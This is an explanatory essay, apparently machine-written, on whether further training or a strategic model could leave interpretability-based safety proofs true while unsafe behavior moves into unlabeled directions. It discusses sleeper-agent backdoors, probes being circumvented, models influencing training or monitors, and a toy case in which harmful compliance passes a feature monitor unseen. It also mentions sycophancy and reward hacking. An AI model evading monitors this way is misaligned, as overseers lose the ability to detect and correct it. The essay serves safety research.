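# Can Optimization Move Unsafe Behavior Outside the Features a Guarantee Covers?

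## Features, probes and further training

A feature guarantee is a mathematical proof about signals inside a neural network to which people have attached a meaning, such as "this request is harmful" or "be cautious here". It shows that some relation between these signals holds for every case in a stated set. For example, it might show that whenever the harm signal is active, the caution signal is at least as strong. Developers usually keep training a network after such a proof exists. It is an open question whether that training, or a model acting strategically, could leave the proof true while an unwanted behavior continues through parts of the network that nobody has labeled.

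### Activations and directions

A neural network is a function made of layers that run one after another, with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes the simplest case, in which a layer takes a vector x and computes σ(Wx + b). The matrix W and the vector b hold weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as "replace negative numbers by zero", that acts on each coordinate separately. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while people use the network. Each layer outputs a vector of numbers, called its activation, which changes with the input. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation for every token at every layer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in many of its experiments. Each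 activation in GPT-2 has 768 numbers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, explains that a single one of the 768 coordinates often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions instead. A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations, and its dot product with an activation measures how strongly the concept is present in that activation.

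Take a toy network with four-dimensional activations, and suppose the direction v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) stands for "this text is about medicine". A sentence about vaccines produces the activation h = (2, −1, 3, 0). The reading is

0.5·2 + 0.5·(−1) + 0.5·3 − 0.5·0 = 1 − 0.5 + 1.5 − 0 = 2.

A sentence about football produces (1, 1, −2, 2), and the same sum comes to −1. The sign and size of the sum indicate which side of the concept the text falls on and how strongly.

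Adding the vector (3, −3, 0, 0) to the first activation gives (5, −4, 3, 0). The reading for medicine is 2.5 − 2 + 1.5 − 0, which is still 2, but the later layers receive a quite different vector and may process it quite differently. In a 768-dimensional activation, one labeled direction leaves a 767-dimensional space in which changes don't affect the reading. Labeling more directions shrinks that space, but people probably still won't have labeled everything, because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly (superposition).

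*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes an interpretability agent that works with a set of tools and finds a concept's direction by a typical method. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the one token that carries the concept, for example a female name in one and a male name in the other. It records the activation at that token, averages the activations for each side of the pairs, and takes the difference of the two means as the concept's direction.

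Directions can also be used to change what a model does. Levine gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table". A suitable direction can be used to read from the last activation that the subject is plural, and adding a suitable vector to that activation makes "are" more likely than "is" as the next word. The two vectors may differ, but for refusal they can be the same. Arditi and colleagues, whose work Levine describes, found a single direction in several public chat models that both predicts whether the model will refuse and turns refusal on or off. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that controls refusal may be only one of several places where the model represents it. This matters for guarantees because finding one such direction does not rule out the others.

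### How people train a probe

A probe is a small classifier that detects a concept in a network's activations. To train a linear probe, researchers collect examples labeled "yes" or "no" for the concept, run each one through the network and store the activations. For an activation vector h, the probe's score is w·h + b, where w has one weight per dimension and b is an offset. Gradient descent adjusts w and b in small steps to reduce the error, until the score is high on the "yes" examples and low on the "no" examples. The network's own weights do not change. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on examples they left out of training. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) repeats this procedure at every layer to find where the concept appears.

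Rescaled to length one, w is also a direction, but not necessarily the one that a difference of means would give. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe's direction is the one that best separates the two classes, which can differ from the direction along which activations move when the concept changes.

A probe may be accurate because it learned the concept from its training examples rather than finding it in the network. A common check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and see how much worse it does. *What are They Thinking?* instead compresses the activations to fewer dimensions, which leaves the probe fewer weights to learn with, and tests whether accuracy holds up. The network may also carry information that its later layers never use, which is harder to rule out, so high accuracy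 shows only that the concept can be read from the activations.

Monitoring often requires only that a feature be readable. Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switch to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. The detector was a difference of means between prompts in which the assistant answers yes or no to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. None of these prompts contained the trigger or the harmful behavior, but the detector still separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Results like this have changed how probes are used. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), probes began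 as a diagnostic for frozen models (models whose weights no longer change) and have since become active safety monitors. A monitor may have to keep working through several rounds of updates to the model.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A probe needs someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. For an activation h it computes

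z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z is a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from them. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using many or large feature values, with λ setting the balance between the two. Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild, h − ĥ, is the residual.

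*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Each SAE has a dictionary of between about 16,000 and one million entries and was trained so that roughly 10 to 150 of them are active at a time.

People, or more often an automated pipeline, label each of these entries by collecting the inputs on which it responds most strongly and summarizing what they have in common. The label is therefore a hypothesis about a direction, and it can be wrong in ways that the strongest examples don't reveal. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "starts with S" that fails to respond to the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" responds instead. McDougall and colleagues call the entries "latents" rather than features, to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the concepts that the model is supposed to contain.

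A labeled feature is any direction or computed quantity that has an attached meaning and that a monitor or a proof uses, whether it comes from a difference of means, a probe or an SAE. The feature map is the function that turns an activation into the values of all the labeled features.

### What it means to verify a network

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a set, whereas testing only runs the network on samples. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the usual form of a safety property: if an input x lies in a set D_in, then the network's output f(x) lies in a set D_out. The best-known example is robustness, where D_in contains every slightly altered version of one image and D_out contains the outputs that give the image its original class.

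A single neuron can illustrate the difference between testing and proof. Let f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1), where x is any number from 0 to 1. Testing might try a thousand values of x and find no output above 1. A proof covers the whole interval at once. Since 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves a value between 0 and 1, no input in the interval can give an output above 1. Verification tools compute bounds like these through many layers, and when the bounds are too loose, they split the input set into pieces and try again.

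Each problem in the annual neural network verification competition consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Searching for counterexamples cannot replace a proof because, as Ladner and Althoff point out about attacks on SAE features, finding a bad input does not rule out a worse one. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports that proofs become difficult for networks of more than a few million neurons, and Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

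A feature guarantee applies this kind of reasoning to labeled features inside the network. Its scope is the set of inputs or activations for which the proof holds.

### Three forms of the question

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text (pretraining). Further training can take several forms. Fine-tuning trains the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples to give it a particular behavior, such as following instructions. Continued training is more next-token training, usually on new text. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs with a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. All three change the weights, and therefore the activations that a given input produces.

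Many worrying behaviors arise during fine-tuning, according to Barez and colleagues, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended). People may well have chosen and labeled the features in a proof before then, so the proof may not cover these behaviors.

In the simplest case, the training objective doesn't mention the labeled features, as when a company fine-tunes its model to write better code. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to change each weight, moves activations wherever this reduces the error, so two internal features that reduce it equally well are equally good as far as training is concerned, as Fel and colleagues put it. The objective therefore neither keeps a concept in its labeled direction nor pushes it away. Practitioners already allow for some movement. For example, McDougall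 and colleagues made SAEs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models by further training the pretrained models' SAEs on chat data.

The pressure is different when training penalizes a labeled feature. Developers then minimize the task error plus λ times a penalty that grows when the feature indicates the unwanted concept. Optimization can lower this penalty by removing the behavior or by changing the activations so that the feature no longer responds. Fel and colleagues call the second result "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to hide. Circumvention requires no such intent, because optimization adjusts the weights in whatever direction lowers the combined error and penalty.

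Only a strategic model involves intent, or something that works like it. Such a model would have information about how people train or monitor it, and would choose its outputs to influence how training changes it or what the monitors report. Evidence that gradient descent can move a concept away from a probe is not yet evidence that a model could cause that move itself.

### Three outcomes

If the feature guarantee still holds after further training, there are three possibilities. The unwanted behavior may be gone. It may persist and still be detectable from the labeled features, in which case a monitor that reads them works as before. Or it may persist but no longer be detectable from them, in which case the guarantee is still true but doesn't protect against that behavior. The last outcome is a relocation if training caused it by moving the behavior onto something the labeled features don't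 capture.

Training can remove a behavior without removing the concept behind it. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell land birds from water birds on pictures in which every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land, so the background alone was enough to classify them. Under some penalties, the classifier largely stopped this unwanted reliance on the background, although the background could still be read almost perfectly from the original direction. Under others, the network stopped representing the background at all. When the penalty stayed on one fixed direction, the network moved its representation of the background to another direction, where the penalty no longer acted. Accuracy on pictures with misleading backgrounds also rose in that run, so it is a clearer example of a relocated concept than of a relocated behavior.

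When a labeled feature stops responding, that is equally consistent with the behavior having disappeared and with it having moved elsewhere. Fel and colleagues stress that neither a lower penalty nor the failure of one detector establishes that the behavior or the concept is gone. Telling these cases apart requires testing the behavior itself on inputs kept out of training, and trying to read the concept again with a new probe trained on the updated model.

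## What a proof about features covers

It is hard to verify anything meaningful about an image classifier because nobody can write "this picture contains wheels" as a condition on pixels. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska et al., 2024) instead states its conditions in terms of concepts inside the network. Its specification language, Con_spec, gives feature guarantees in the full sense and is simple enough to analyze completely.

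### Con_spec and what a specification depends on

The basic statement in Con_spec is the strength predicate, written con₁ > con₂. It is true of an image when the network represents the first concept more strongly than the second. Another basic statement, predict(c), is true when the classifier outputs class c. Users combine the two with "not", "and" and "or" to write specifications such as

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

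An image violates this specification only if the classifier outputs "truck" while ears are at least as strong as wheels. Mangal and colleagues treat it as a check that the classifier outputs "truck" for the right reasons. They also write a specification with the output on the right side of the implication, hasCon(ears) ⇒ not predict(truck), where hasCon(ears) means that ears are stronger than every other concept on a list.

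These statements have no truth value until someone decides how to measure the strength of a concept. Con_spec leaves that decision open. Its feature map, called rep in the paper, assigns each concept a function from images to numbers, and any function will do as far as the language is concerned. A specification e is therefore true or false only relative to a classifier f, a feature map rep and a scope B:

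(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if e is true for every x in B.

Changing f, rep or B gives a new claim, and the old proof doesn't automatically carry over to it.

### From the whole network to its last layer

Mangal and colleagues split the classifier into an encoder, which turns an image x into an activation w = f_enc(x), and a head, which turns w into one score per class. They use ResNet18, a standard image network in which w has 512 numbers and the head is a single linear layer.

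They take the concept directions from another model, OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and its training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. To get a direction q for "metallic", they put the word into several dozen caption templates, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average CLIP's text vectors for the captions. They then fit an affine map z = Mw + d from ResNet18's activations w to CLIP's image vectors by minimizing the average squared distance over the training images. The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between z and q.

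Their main theorem uses the fact that the predicted class and all the concept strengths depend on the image only through w. It follows that

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e if and only if (f_head, rep′, f_enc(B)) ⊨ e,

where rep′ is the same feature map applied directly to activations and f_enc(B) is the set of activations that the images in B produce. The proof goes by induction on the structure of the specification. The two basic statements have the same truth value for an image as for its activation, and "not", "and" and "or" preserve this. The theorem removes the whole encoder from the problem. What remains of the classifier is a head with 512 × 10 weights and 10 offsets.

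The set f_enc(B) has no simple description, so Mangal and colleagues use a box instead. Each coordinate of w may range from its smallest to its largest value over some chosen set of images. A solver then looks for a counterexample, which for the truck specification is an activation in the box that gives "truck" the highest score and makes ears stronger than wheels. Computing a cosine means dividing by the length of z, which isn't linear, but the same division appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The remaining constraints are linear, so the search is a linear program. The solver maximizes ε, the amount by which ears exceed wheels. If no activation in the box makes ε positive, the specification holds throughout the box, apart from exact ties.

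### The case study and its violations

The images come from RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 pictures in ten classes with human annotations for 18 attributes, which serve as the concepts. ResNet18 classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly. A concept counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones, which makes 72 strength predicates. The ten classes have 522 in total. The fitted map has an R² of 0.786 on test images, so it leaves about a fifth of the variation in CLIP's vectors unexplained.

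Mangal and colleagues tried to prove only those predicates that already held on more than 95% of the training images. No linear program took more than a few seconds. They report results for trucks and cars in three kinds of scope:

- The box around all images that the classifier assigns to the class left clear violations. For trucks, "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large one and "rectangular > patterned" the smallest.
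- The box around only the correctly classified images had smaller violations for every specification.
- Splitting each class into groups with similar neuron patterns gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. Violations fell again, and different boxes satisfied different specifications. All the specifications held together in only three of these boxes, and each of the three contained a single image.

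They also tried to verify CLIP itself as a classifier, and the solver found a counterexample to every specification it checked. The largest violation grew from about 0.3 to about 6 as the box widened from 0.25 to 2 standard deviations on each side of the mean.

A counterexample here is a point in a box and need not correspond to any picture. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to points that don't. They conclude that proofs are possible for networks of this size but that the properties hold only in small regions. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used the same predicates without proofs in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, a follow-up by most of the same people. They compared each new image's pattern of true and false predicates with the patterns typical of right and wrong classifications, and detected misclassified and adversarially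 altered images with about 80% accuracy. This statistical monitor may well be more useful in practice, but it gives no guarantee about the next image.

### The directions that no strength predicate detects

Once the length of z cancels, each concept contributes one linear reading of the activation, uᵢ·w + cᵢ, where uᵢ = Mᵀqᵢ/‖qᵢ‖ and cᵢ is a constant. Adding a vector v to w leaves all 18 readings unchanged if uᵢ·v = 0 for every i. These are 18 linear equations in 512 unknowns, so the solutions form a space of at least 512 − 18 = 494 dimensions. Moving within this space may change the length of z, but that scales all 18 cosines by the same factor, so no comparison between them flips. The exact minimum is 495 dimensions, because the predicates depend only on differences between readings, and 18 readings have at most 17 independent differences. A better fit between ResNet18 and CLIP would not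 reduce this minimum.

Most of the 494 directions don't affect the classifier either, because its decision depends on the differences between ten scores, and at most nine independent directions can change those. But Con_spec doesn't require those nine to be among the directions that the concepts detect. Unless some weighted sum of the nine score differences is also a combination of the concept readings, there is a direction that raises the truck score above every other class's score without changing any strength predicate.

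This probably helps explain why the specifications held only in small boxes. If an activation that the classifier labels "dog", where ears are stronger than wheels, is moved far enough along such a direction, the label becomes "truck" while ears are still stronger than wheels, which violates the specification. Only the boundary of the box can prevent this, and a larger box leaves more room for it to happen.

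### Certificates for sparse autoencoders

This way of counting doesn't carry over directly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One SAE for GPT-2 has 24,576 features for an activation of 768 numbers, so the features can easily span the whole space. They still miss the residual, which is the difference between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it.

Ladner and Althoff prove a limit on the residual. They take a sentence, pick a word in it, and record the activation at that word for many paraphrases of the sentence. The smallest box containing these activations is the scope. They call the SAE δ-equivalent to the model on this box if

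‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in the box,

so that no coordinate of the residual is larger than δ. The same definition works for a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the output of one of the model's MLP layers (the layers that process each token separately) rather than rebuilding an activation. To prove a bound, they combine the model's layer and its sparse substitute into one network that outputs the difference between the two, and run an ordinary verifier on it. A search finds the smallest δ that the verifier can prove. Attacks that try to make the difference as large as possible give a lower limit, so the true value lies somewhere in between.

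The proved δ for the SAE at layer 1 of GPT-2 was typically below 1, about as much as the model's own activations move under such paraphrases. Both limits grew in later layers, so the increase isn't just a weakness of the verifier. Including the verifier's bounds in the SAE's training objective cut the proved δ at layer 6 by about 90%, but the median was still around 50 in boxes that extended a median of only 0.69 from their center.

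Even if no coordinate of the residual exceeds a small bound δ, the residual can have a much larger component along an unlabeled direction. Its component along a unit vector u can be as large as δ times the sum of the absolute values of u's coordinates. In 768 dimensions, that sum reaches √768 when u spreads evenly over all the coordinates, so the component can be about 27.7 times δ.

A small residual also doesn't show that the labels are right or complete. Ladner and Althoff note that an SAE whose features always responded in the same safe way would look perfectly stable whatever the model did, so they verify faithfulness as well as stability. They add that a faithful SAE may still have too few features to represent an unsafe one. They could prove that two or three of the 20 strongest features stay in the top 20 throughout a box, but not the rest, and paraphrases can in fact change which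 features are strongest. Their bounds also apply to only one layer at a time. A proof about all of GPT-2 would require each block's output box to fit inside the next block's input box, and at layer 6 the boxes were still about five times too small.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, certify an average instead of a worst case. They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how well this patched model predicts the next token. The loss is in bits, and a lower loss means better prediction. If R is the original model's average loss on all text from some source, then with a chosen probability

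R ≤ (loss of the patched model) + (average change in loss from patching) + Δ·η + (sampling error).

Here η is the share of test sequences that need an SAE feature absent from an earlier calibration sample, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss on one sequence. The patched model in the first term may use only features from the calibration sample. For the SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, the first three terms (6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05) add up to about 7.17 bits. With 10,000 test sequences, the sampling error adds 0.75, so the certificate is 7.92 bits. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 16.97 bits, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative when it is below that level.

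At layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, the first three terms alone exceeded 16.97 bits, so no amount of test data could produce an informative certificate. Llama is the same model in every case, with a loss of about 5.3 bits, so these failures reflect how much of its computation the SAE loses. The paper acknowledges that one can certify the model's loss more tightly without an SAE. It aims to test whether the reconstruction preserves enough of the model to support a bound.

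This standard is loose, though. Even at layer 30, the patched model's most likely next token matched the original's only 67% of the time. Rare events also have little effect on an average. If patching completely changed the model's behavior on one sequence in 10,000, the average loss would move by at most 16.97/10,000, or about 0.0017 bits, so a backdoor that rare would barely affect the certificate. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that they don't address what individual features mean.

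### Certificates for circuits and attention heads

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers think is responsible for some behavior. To test one, they usually fix everything outside it to constant values (patching) and compare the outputs with those of the full network. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) turn this test into a proof by feeding the circuit and the full network together into a verifier and bounding the difference between their outputs.

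A circuit is input-robust if, with the rest of the network fixed to chosen constants, its output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. It is patching-robust if, for a given set of reference inputs, its output stays within the tolerance when the rest of the network takes any combination of values that some input in the region can produce. Patching robustness is especially relevant to unlabeled directions because it limits the effect of all parts of the network outside the circuit without anyone having to know what those parts represent.

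On four small image-recognition benchmarks, a standard method that tests sample inputs found circuits that were input-robust in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The method with proofs reached 100% by construction, and its circuits were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, the average size rose from about 16 components to about 19. The method with proofs took 3 to 50 minutes to find each circuit, while the standard method took less than a second. Proofs of patching robustness took up to about 90 minutes. Hadad and colleagues say verification tools can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

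Their paper also contains a toy network that shows why a faithful circuit may not be the only one. The network has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components whose outputs it combines with exclusive or (XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1). The network's output always equals x₂. One component computes x₂ by itself. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and XORing these also gives x₂. These two circuits share no components, and each reproduces the network's output exactly. A proof that one of them is faithful would therefore not show that the network computes the function only there.

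In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply similar methods to attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each token draws on the others. To certify a head on a sentence, they prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same under every small change to the input vectors. Earlier work had labeled two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 "duplicate-token heads" because they attend to earlier copies of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. When each coordinate could change by up to 0.0005, they certified one head on all 60 sentences and the other on a single sentence. Two heads with the same label may therefore support very different guarantees.

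This result covers a tiny region. By the paper's calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 covers just 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certified region probably contains no sentence other than the original. At 0.002, neither head passed for any sentence. The proofs for deeper layers are weaker than those for the first layer because they rely on an error estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2.

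All of these certificates are for fixed weights. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal treat the model and the SAE as frozen, Ladner and Althoff prove each bound for a given model and SAE, and Hadad and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both state their definitions for a given network. Even one more training step produces a different network. The proof still holds for the original network, but whether any of it can be reused for the new one is a separate problem.

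### A proof that stays true while behavior changes

A small example shows how the relation in a proof can also remain true of the new network and still stop protecting anyone. Suppose a language model has three internal features with values between 0 and 1. Two have labels: h1 measures how strongly the model recognizes a request as harmful, and h2 measures how strongly it leans toward refusing. Nobody has labeled h3. Developers have proved that

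if h1 ≥ 0.5, then h2 ≥ h1.

The model complies with a request when its score, 1 − 2·h2, is above 0. If h1 is at least 0.5, then h2 is too, so the score is at most 1 − 2·0.5 = 0. The model therefore never complies with a request that it clearly recognizes as harmful.

Now suppose further training leaves the computation of h1 and h2 alone but changes the score to

1 − 2·h2 + 3·h3.

The proved relation still holds, since it involves only h1 and h2. But when h3 = 1, the score is 4 − 2·h2, which is at least 2 because h2 can't exceed 1. The model now complies with every request that fully activates h3, however harmful. For example, a request with h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.95 had an old score of −0.9. Its new score is the same when h3 = 0, becomes positive once h3 exceeds 0.3, and reaches 2.1 when h3 = 1. In all of these cases, a monitor that reads the two labeled features would report strong recognition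 of harm and strong refusal.

Rechecking the relation between h1 and h2 would not reveal the change. Developers would have to recheck a property that names the output:

if h1 ≥ 0.5, then the score is at most 0, for every h3 from 0 to 1.

The old model has this property because its score can't exceed 0 under that condition. In the new model the score can reach 1 − 2·0.5 + 3·1 = 3, and a verifier would return the counterexample h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0.5, h3 = 1. It matters that the check covers all values of h3, because with h3 fixed at 0 the old and new scores are identical and the new model passes. The new model would also pass a test that used only inputs on which h3 stays near 0.

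Nobody has to discover or label h3 to run this check, because the whole activation can vary, as all 512 coordinates do in Con_spec's linear program. However, the check can produce false alarms. If no actual request produces both h1 ≥ 0.5 and a large h3, the counterexample is a point that the model never reaches, like many of the violations in the ResNet18 boxes. Patching robustness avoids some of these false alarms by considering only values that inputs in the region can produce, but that makes the proof harder to compute.

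### Four things every such proof depends on

Mangal and colleagues note that their proofs are sound only under the meaning the feature map gives each concept, and two reasonable maps can disagree. In one of their examples, ResNet18 misclassifies a plane as a ship. CLIP's own encoder places the picture nearest to "plane", but the fitted map from ResNet18's activations into CLIP's space places it nearest to "ship". A strength predicate could likewise be true under one map and false under the other.

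A proof about a box around known activations covers a new input only if that input's activation falls inside the box. A certificate for an average applies only to text from the same source as the test data, and even there it allows rare exceptions.

It isn't always obvious which weights a proof uses. Con_spec's linear program contains the head, the fitted map and the box, but not the encoder. If developers fine-tune only the encoder and rerun the program, they will get the same answer, because none of the program's numbers have changed. But after the fine-tuning, images may produce activations outside the box, or activations inside it for which the old map no longer measures the concepts correctly.

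A proof's conclusion may concern a model's behavior or only its features. The relation between h1 and h2 concerns only features. "Predict truck implies wheels stronger than ears" restricts behavior, even though the output is in the condition, because it is equivalent to "if wheels are not stronger than ears, the classifier does not output truck". Some verifiers for language models don't use features. *BEAVER* (2025) works with the probability, over all possible outputs, that a model's output satisfies a property, but it may leave sequences unresolved if their probability is below a tolerance. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guaranteed bounds on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. Moving a behavior to another internal direction can't get around such a bound, but further training changes the output probabilities, so the bound would need a new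 proof.

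## How much of a model lies outside its labeled features

Mangal and colleagues labeled 18 concepts in ResNet18's 512-dimensional activations, which left at least 494 dimensions unlabeled. That count probably understates how much of the model is unlabeled, because a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions.

### Superposition and its cost

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to show how this works. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx, then tries to rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity, meaning how often each feature was absent. When features were rarely absent, training gave the two most important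 ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, training kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, and their directions formed a pentagon.

Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Suppose the five directions are unit vectors 72° apart and only feature 1 is present, with value 1. The dot products of h with the five directions are then 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative values, and a bias of −0.31 removes the two false positives but also shrinks the correct value from 1 to 0.69. This correction fails when features 1 and 3 are both present. The dot product for each is then only 0.19, while the dot product for feature 2, whose direction lies between theirs, is 0.62. After the bias and ReLU, the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, and misses both features that are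 present.

Errors like this matter little if the features rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which two features share one dimension. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the network stores h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) recover both features exactly unless both are present, in which case h is 0 and both readings are wrong. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing only f₁ and always reading f₂ as 0 gives an error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a smaller error when p is below 1/2, and one 50 times smaller at p = 0.01. The best linear readout of h explains only half of each feature's variance, however small p is, so a weak result from a linear probe doesn't show that a feature is absent.

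These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are weaker evidence for superposition than people often assume. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles to each other produce the same pattern if both directions lie at 45° to the neurons. Random initialization can also produce it, even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

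### Why a safety claim needs a complete list

Elhage and colleagues would like to show that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive people. They argue that such a claim has to cover every feature, so someone must first be able to list them all. The same is true of the claim that no feature for deceptive behavior takes part in certain computations. This claim is more useful than showing that the model has no deception feature, since a model that represents the world will probably represent deception too.

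Superposition prevents researchers from building the list one direction at a time, by finding a meaningful direction, removing it from the activations and searching what is left. The directions overlap, so removing one also removes part of the others.

A feature guarantee doesn't need the full list of features, because it covers only the ones it names. But concluding from it that the model won't misbehave requires either the full list or a proof about the output, like the one that exposed the effect of h3 in the earlier example.

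### How many directions there is room for

In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly orthogonal, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with d. A short calculation gives a figure. For two random unit vectors u and v, a standard bound is

P(|u·v| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−dε²/2).

Here u·v is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and ε is the overlap that no pair may reach. A set of N vectors contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair reaches ε is no larger than the sum of the chances for each pair, which is less than N²·exp(−dε²/2). If N is at most exp(dε²/4), this bound is at most 1. The chance that some pair reaches ε is then below 1, so there is at least one set of N vectors in which no pair does.

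With d = 4,096, the activation size in Llama-3-8B, ε = 0.1 gives exp(10.24), or about 28,000 directions, and ε = 0.2 gives exp(40.96), or about 6 × 10¹⁷. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, ε = 0.2 gives only about 2,200. Random sampling is enough to find such directions, since a random set with a tenth as many vectors meets the same condition more than 99% of the time.

Suppose the direction of an unlabeled concept has a cosine of 0.1 with a labeled direction. If the concept is present at strength 3, it moves the monitor's reading of the labeled direction by only 0.3, which could easily be mistaken for noise.

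However, these figures count possible directions, whether or not a model uses them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyzes the same kind of toy model and distinguishes networks that keep every feature (full representation) from networks that keep more features than they have dimensions but still drop some (partial representation).

A network also has to read its features back. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane at 120° to one another, which are as far apart as possible but add up to zero. If all three features are equally active, the activation is the same as if none were, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. More generally, if a single linear readout has to work for every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as k². The limit on how many features can be active at once is therefore much tighter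 than the limit on how many there can be in total. So the 28,000 means only that there can be others beyond even a long list of labeled features. It isn't an estimate of how many unlabeled features a model has.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

SAEs are an attempt to produce the list automatically, and the residual is one place to look for what they miss. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much structure the residual has. They collected activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models at about 247,000 tokens, ran them through published SAEs, and fitted a linear map that predicts the residual from the activation. If an SAE misses a feature with a fixed direction, that feature's contribution stays in the residual, and a linear map should recover some of it. On held-out activations, the map explained between 15% and 72%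 of the variance in an average coordinate of the residual, depending on the SAE. A similar regression explained 70–95% of the variance in the residual's squared length, so much of what SAEs miss is systematic.

The part that the linear map can't predict seems to differ in kind from the part it can. In the middle layers, with the number of active features held fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, while the linear part shrank. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and their features scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are small, but they fit Engels and colleagues' view that the nonlinear part mostly doesn't consist of ordinary features that a larger SAE would eventually learn.

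For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the unexplained share of the variance fits the formula 0.186 + 2.708·w^(−0.317), where w is the number of entries in the dictionary. This gives 31% for about 16,000 entries and 22% for about a million. The formula never falls below 18.6%, but that limit is an extrapolation beyond the dictionary sizes measured.

Part of the gap also depends on the text an SAE is trained on. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 using only medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones and left a smaller residual that was harder to predict linearly. O'Neill and colleagues also cite a case more obviously relevant to safety, in which SAEs trained on pretraining text had no feature for refusal but SAEs trained on chat data did. But developers can choose the right text only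 if they know in advance where to look for a behavior.
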